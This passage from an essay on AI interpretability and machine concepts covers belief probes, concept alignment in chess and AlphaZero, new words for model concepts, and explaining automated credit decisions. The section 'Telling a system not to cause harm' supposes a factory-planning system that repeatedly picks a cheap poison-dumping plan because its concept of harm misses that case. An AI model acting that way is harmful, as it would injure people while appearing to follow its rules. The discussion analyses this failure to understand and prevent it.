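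Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. The network's best internal map of positions had an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared on it as a fuzzy cloud. A network that cannot recover distances reliably is unlikely to work out a force that depends on them.

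Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network positions as continuous numbers, added noise to its training inputs so that it would cope with its own small errors, and limited how many earlier positions it could use. When the network could use many earlier positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued it, as Kepler would have done. It formed states that encoded the forces when it had only the most recent positions. In Newton's mechanics, two successive positions are enough to work out the next if the time between them is short.

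The limit on memory builds some information about physics into the network, so it did not find the law from the data alone. But the study refutes the idea that this kind of network can never get beyond curve-fitting. It also matters to the dispute about interpretation, because an interpreter who may use all the physical facts can tell the network that continues a curve from the one that computes a force, even though good predictions of orbits alone would not distinguish them.

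### Tests for something like belief

A state that carries the position of a planet is still far from a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make a state in a language model belief-like. They look for some internal mark by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and which it uses, together with other information, to decide what to write. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

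- Accuracy: the mark is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the mark respects logic and survives rewording. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same kind of mark works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the mark affects what the model writes in the way a belief would.

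They illustrate the last condition with a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

Accuracy alone proved to be a poor guide. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to separate true sentences from false ones, but used only sentences without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The probes did this badly even after some training on other negated sentences. They may have been detecting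 something like whether the words of a sentence belong together, which adding "not" hardly changes.

Burns and colleagues looked for a feature whose answers were consistent with one another, without using labels for which sentences were true. This method was also fragile, because many features besides truth are consistent. Marks and Tegmark then looked for features that tracked truth across logical combinations of sentences. They found that the direction in the activations separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, but expect better techniques to make the condition easier to meet.

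These failures show that the early probes had found the wrong feature, but they leave open whether the models had a feature for truth that a better probe could find. Researchers can fairly easily add negations to a test, but ruling out features such as "most Westerners believe this" or "the scientific community accepts this" is much harder. They can only score a probe on sentences whose truth value they are sure of, and for nearly all of those, accepted opinion is correct.

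### Rain and reports of rain

The same difficulty affects evidence about real places and events. Liu and colleagues mention that Gurnee and Tegmark found a map of the world when they projected a model's vectors onto a suitable plane. The map can naturally be described as representing where places are, but it could also reflect how people write about places, if they tend to mention neighbouring ones together. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* favours the second kind of description for models that have only been pretrained.

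Suppose researchers find a state that is active whenever a text describes a rainy day. A probe can detect it, and when they suppress it, the model stops mentioning umbrellas. They would get both results whether the state meant that it is raining or that people write that it is raining. Harding accepts that when researchers cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about another, there may be no fact about which of them a state represents. When some inputs have one property without the other, researchers can run the experiment on those.

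Researchers could separate the weather from reports of it by creating the texts themselves. They might simulate a town for 1,000 days and produce several documents for each day, including a wind reading, a list of bus delays, a shop's sales and a newspaper column on whether it rained. The columnist works behind a hill, where it is always dry in a west wind, so he or she writes "dry" on west-wind days, whatever the weather in town. Suppose this makes the column wrong on 200 days.

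After training a language model on these documents, the researchers would train a probe on the model's activations from the other 800 days. Because the column is right on those days, the probe could be reading either whether it is raining in town or whether the column says so. The researchers would then test the probe on the 200 days when it rained but the column said "dry", after the model had read about the wind and the bus delays. If the probe indicates rain on 190 of those days, the state follows the weather, whereas if it indicates rain on only 10, the state follows the column.

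An intervention could test how the model uses the state. On a dry day with a west wind, the researchers would change the state from dry to wet and let the model write both the sales record and the column. If the model uses the state as information about the weather, the sales record should show more umbrellas sold, while the column should still read "dry". If the state is about the column, only the column should change. The model might contain both kinds of state, since each would help it predict different documents.

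The researchers could also train a second model without the bus delays and the sales. The weather would then leave no trace except in the column, like the bridge's opening date, which most writers got wrong. If training can select states because they track the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, a weather state should form in the first model, where it improves predictions. Nothing in the second model's training would favour such a state.

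A sceptic could still say that the state in the first model represents a pattern in the town's documents, that all of them except the column are the kind found on wet days. The researchers could reply by adding a new kind of document, such as readings from a river gauge. If the model needed only a few examples to connect the gauge with the state, the sceptic would have to extend the description to cover the gauge, then extend it again for the next kind of document.

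However, new documents could never rule out every such description, because rain can affect a text-only model only through text. The images on the frog's retina raised the same problem. We therefore need a theory of content to decide whether the state represents the rain or the pattern in the documents. A teleosemanticist would ask which of the two explains why training kept the state. Cappelen and Dever's 2021 principle favours the rain if people learn more by reading the state as being about rain.

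## Do machine concepts match human concepts?

A network that tracks rain uses a category people already have. If machines also have alien contents, some of their states must track categories that people lack. To look for such states, researchers first have to decide what counts as a match between a machine's concept and a human one.

### Ways for concepts to match

In the simplest kind of match, a machine and a person sort cases the same way. A network would match the human concept of a dog if it responded to every picture that people say shows a dog, and to no others. But researchers can test only a limited number of cases. OpenAI found a single unit whose activity correlated with how positive a text was, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that the unit differs from human ideas of sentiment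 in ways nobody has worked out. Concepts can also differ even if they agree on every case. Having a heart would not be the same as having kidneys even if every animal with one also had the other.

Concepts may instead match in their similarity relations. People find a wolf more like a dog than like a teapot, and a network may arrange its vectors in the same way. To test this, researchers can collect people's similarity ratings for every pair of items, compute the network's similarities for the same pairs, and correlate the two. But human similarity does not always behave like distance. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's finding that it depends on context and can be asymmetric. For example, people may judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. Robert Nosofsky later showed that distances fit human judgements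 very well if researchers weight each dimension according to context. Even a perfect match between human and network similarities would not settle what the network's states are about, because different assignments of meaning can preserve the same relations. If "north" meant east, "east" meant south, and so on around the compass, the four directions would still be related to one another in the same way.

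The strictest requirement is that people and the machine use the concept in the same inferences. Anyone who has the concept of poison will conclude that a poisoned drink is unsafe to serve. A network might distinguish poisoned drinks from safe ones perfectly, yet contain nothing that leads from "poisoned" to "do not serve".

### Similarity judgements and chess concepts

Language models match human judgments of similarity fairly well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million answers to questions about which of three objects is least like the other two. People, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which also takes in images, answered such questions about 1,854 objects. There are more than a billion possible trios, so the researchers used each set of answers to place the objects in a 66-dimensional space that accounts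 for the choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to name, such as having to do with animals or having a fine-grained pattern. The models' spaces closely resembled the one derived from people's answers.

The match is looser for sentences. In the second study of *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), the correlations between models and people for sarcasm and Gen Z slang were between 0.55 and 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is fairly high, but people agreed with each other more than with the models.

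Language models learned from human writing, so we would expect them to reproduce many of the similarities people see. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, is better evidence that different kinds of minds can arrive at the same concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its network, which suggests that some concepts are useful to anyone who plays chess well.

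*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, reports a less favourable result for a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. The researchers trained probes to detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away. In the early layers, the probes were up to 85 per cent accurate. By the fifteenth of the network's 18 layers, their accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, not much better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the network's representations become more alien as they become more useful for winning.

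There are more ordinary explanations. The late layers select the move, and the network may discard information about the centre once it has used it. The probes may also have been trained with the wrong labels. Probes on the Othello network did badly until researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". The result shows that certain human concepts become harder to read in the late layers, which is a much weaker claim than that alien concepts have replaced them.

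They ran a more telling test with Chess960, in which the pieces start in random positions on the back row. Memorised openings are useless there, but a knight outpost is the same as in ordinary chess. Probes trained on ordinary chess did 1 to 12 percentage points worse on Chess960, depending on the concept and the type of probe. For knight outposts, one type's score fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. The pattern in the network therefore seems to depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces, unlike a good player's concept of an outpost, which carries over to the new game.

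Researchers also disagree about whether networks come to resemble each other. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, report that Huh and colleagues expect increasingly capable models to converge on one statistical picture of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence for this once they corrected for model size, though the models still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours. Even if all models converged completely, that would not show that they share our concepts, because they could all draw a distinction that people lack.

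### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player, so AlphaZero may use concepts that no player has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such concepts and teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and worked in four steps:

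1. **Finding candidates.** Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it chose and others it rejected. They looked for a vector *v*, with most of its entries zero, such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the rejected continuation. Whatever *v* stands for is then at least as present in the plan AlphaZero chose as in the one it rejected.
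2. **Checking that they can be taught.** The researchers collected other positions in which the same vector separated good plans from poor ones. They used some of these to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in them, and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
3. **Checking that they are new.** They tried to rebuild each vector from activation patterns that occur in AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns that occur when the network processes grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining.
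4. **Teaching people.** Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together.

All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
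| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work, and without it White would have been lost.

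The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They point out that the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. When they taught the concepts to the earlier version of AlphaZero, they ruled out a similar explanation by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved it much less. The grandmaster study had no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero solutions. If such a group had improved just as much, the gain would not have come from the particular concepts.

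The result is some evidence of integration, in which people acquire the machine's content, rather than bridging, in which they pair it with content of their own. The players learned from examples, and nobody gave them a human concept to use as a substitute. The researchers mapped how one of the new concepts relates to known ones such as space, which is a step towards bridging, but they did not use this in the teaching. The evidence for integration is incomplete, because the players only had to find good moves. Someone who had acquired the concept should also be able to pick out the positions where it applies from a mixed set, and the study did not test this.

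Schut and colleagues think these concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, so it is also doubtful that the concepts are alien. For example, grandmasters know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but they rarely see a reason to connect the two in such a position.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no name for what they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words for machine concepts and for human concepts they want machines to use. A new word is short enough to combine with other words. It also makes people less likely to assume that a machine's concept is one of their own, as they might with the label "sentiment neuron."

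One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. Each training example consists of a request containing the new word, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The word comes to stand for whatever makes the preferred answers more probable.

Two of their experiments used new words to teach human concepts to Gemma, a small model from Google. In one, Gemma never met the length requirement when an ordinary prompt asked for, say, 600 to 1,000 words, but met it much more often when a new word replaced "ensure". In the other, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number, whereas ten random guesses would have had a 69 per cent chance. A new word for variety made its guesses much more varied.

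Only their last experiment tried to convey a machine concept to humans. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for answers that were extremely good in this new sense, Gemma produced answers that it scored at 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The printed example of a "good" answer is effusive, while the opposite request produced a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. The word therefore captures something about Gemma's standards, but the difference in scores is small, and people still have to work out what the word means from examples.

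In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple features of answers, such as flattery or being only one sentence long. On average, using the new word closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. Replacing the word in the prompt with the model's own description of it closed 83 per cent. The description did worst for a word that meant using "like" a lot, closing only 32 per cent, although any person could explain that concept in a few words. A model's bad description of a concept is therefore little evidence that the concept is alien.

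The strangest result came when the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, and it offered "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. People already know what a short answer is, and only the link to the word "lack" is alien, so the case is closer to an odd dialect than to a concept humans don't have.

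### Xeno-interpretability

Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to look directly for *xeno-representations*, which are distinctions that a model represents and uses although humans have no adequate concept for them. They argue that current methods are bound to miss these because a probe needs labels, and people can supply labels only for concepts they have. This helps explain why researchers keep finding familiar concepts.

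Their mathematical argument is that a network with infinitely many possible states would have more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions would have no description. Real networks have finitely many states, but *N* states still allow 2*ᴺ* divisions. For example, three units that are each on or off have 8 states and 256 divisions. The argument shows little by itself, because the same is true of three light switches, which have no thoughts. The paper accepts that most divisions are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses.

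The paper reports no such experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a model has a state that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program. People might call this "expectation violation", but the model might be tracking something more precise.

The proposal separates *designation*, which is knowing how to locate a state and change it, from *interpretation*, which is knowing what it represents in human terms. Researchers would measure several things:

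- **Recurrence:** whether the same pattern appears across different prompts and sets of data.
- **Causal effect:** whether changing the state changes the output more than equally large random changes do. For a state *Z* and an output *Y*, this means comparing *P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + *δ*)) with *P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*)), where "do" indicates that researchers set the value themselves. The evidence can take the form of a ratio: how probable the results are if this particular state has an effect of its own, divided by how probable they are if any disturbance would have done the same.
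- **Geometry:** which other states lie nearby, how many dimensions the pattern has, and whether it persists from layer to layer.
- **Resistance to labelling:** whether attempts to name the state give weak or unstable answers while the state itself remains stable.

The first three would be good evidence that the model uses the state. Resistance to labelling is harder to interpret. Networks can store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap, so a state that responded to both maps and lullabies might just be two ordinary concepts that overlap. Researchers may also have failed to think of the right label. Schut and colleagues used a test that would help, in which people study examples and then try new cases. If intelligent people could not learn a distinction from thousands of examples but a second network learned it easily, that would be much better evidence of a non-human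 concept than the lack of a label.

### Missing, long or just hard

Failure to learn a distinction would still not prove that humans lack the content, because the distinction might only be too long or complicated to take in. In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu 2025), the amount of explanation needed to share a concept depends on what the other person already knows. Someone who has never seen an avocado can grasp the idea from a few examples, but introducing horses to people who had never seen anything like them would take a long explanation. Hu measures this amount with *K*(*x* | *y*), the length of the shortest program that produces *x* given *y*. If *x* is a machine's category and *y* is what a person already knows, a small value means that the person needs only a short explanation to grasp the category.

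Nobody can compute *K* in general. A short description proves that a content is easy to share, but no amount of searching can prove that a short description doesn't exist. Researchers can therefore show that a seemingly alien concept is familiar, but they will have much more trouble showing that a concept really is alien.

Mathematics provides clear cases of contents that are long without being alien. Pierucci and colleagues mention the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They ask whether people will increasingly be able to verify results before they understand them. That may well happen without any alien content. A computer-checked proof can run to millions of lines and still define every term through earlier terms that mathematicians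 share. Nobody could hold it all in mind, but a mathematician could look up any line and find out what it means. People would lack an overview of the proof, or a sense of why its steps are natural.

Much of the case for new words also holds if machines have no alien contents, meaning contents that humans cannot have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description might be possible for any concept, but reply that people would communicate badly if they had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. The two problems still need different remedies. People can shorten, teach or check a long description, but bridging is the only option for a content that humans cannot have.

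### Telling a system not to cause harm

If a system has no concept of harm, Cappelen and Dever suggest finding a related concept that it does have and using that to state the rule. Engineers could also train a new word on examples of harmful and harmless actions. Either way, they would need to know how well the result matched the human concept, and the share of cases sorted correctly can be a badly misleading measure of that.

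Suppose a system's concept of harm agrees with ours on 99 of 100 plans for running a factory, and the remaining plan dumps a poison that the system does not class as harmful. Someone choosing at random would pick that plan one time in a hundred. But the system discards the plans it classes as harmful and picks the cheapest of the rest. Dumping poison is cheap, so the system may pick that plan every time. Searching for the best option can therefore lead a system to the cases where its concept differs from ours much more often than random choice would.

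Whether the system draws the same inferences as humans also matters. It might classify the poison correctly when someone asks about it, but not use that classification when it chooses a plan. Engineers could test this by changing the state that marks a plan as harmful and checking whether the system's choice changes.

How to describe the failure depends on the theory of content. If the system's word "harm" gets its reference from human speakers, the rule it received was about harm, and it broke the rule. If training gave an internal state the function of tracking what its judges marked as harmful, and the judges never considered this poison, that state may have worked as training shaped it to. The first description suggests correcting how the system applies the rule, while the second suggests that the training examples were at fault.

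### What the bank owes Lucie

A mismatch also makes a system's decisions harder to explain. Cappelen and Dever point to European data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" behind certain automated decisions. They note that this information is hard to provide even if a system's contents are like ours, and harder if they are not.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided in case C-203/22 what the phrase requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in this position can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would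 have led to a different result.

The bank's first answer to Lucie fails this standard because showing her 150,000 weights explains nothing. Telling her that her score would have been 620 if she had paid on time might meet it. In this respect, the judgment requires less than Cappelen and Dever feared, because such an explanation can be accurate even if the network's categories are alien.

An explanation that names a principle is riskier. Suppose a state in SmartCredit lowers the score of 500 applicants, and the closest human description, "irregular income", fits 400 of them. The bank could report that its description is right four times out of five. But if Lucie is one of the other 100, with a steady salary, the explanation she receives is false. A rough match would be good enough for an engineer studying the whole system, but not for an applicant who wants to know about her own case.

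Changing the data has limits as well. If the state depends on a combination of Lucie's payments, her address and the accounts she follows, changing any one of them may leave the score at 550. The bank would then have to change several at once, and might learn only that she would have got the loan if she had lived elsewhere, paid earlier and followed fewer fans of French film. That would help her challenge the decision if the address made a difference, but she still would not know what the three things have in common.
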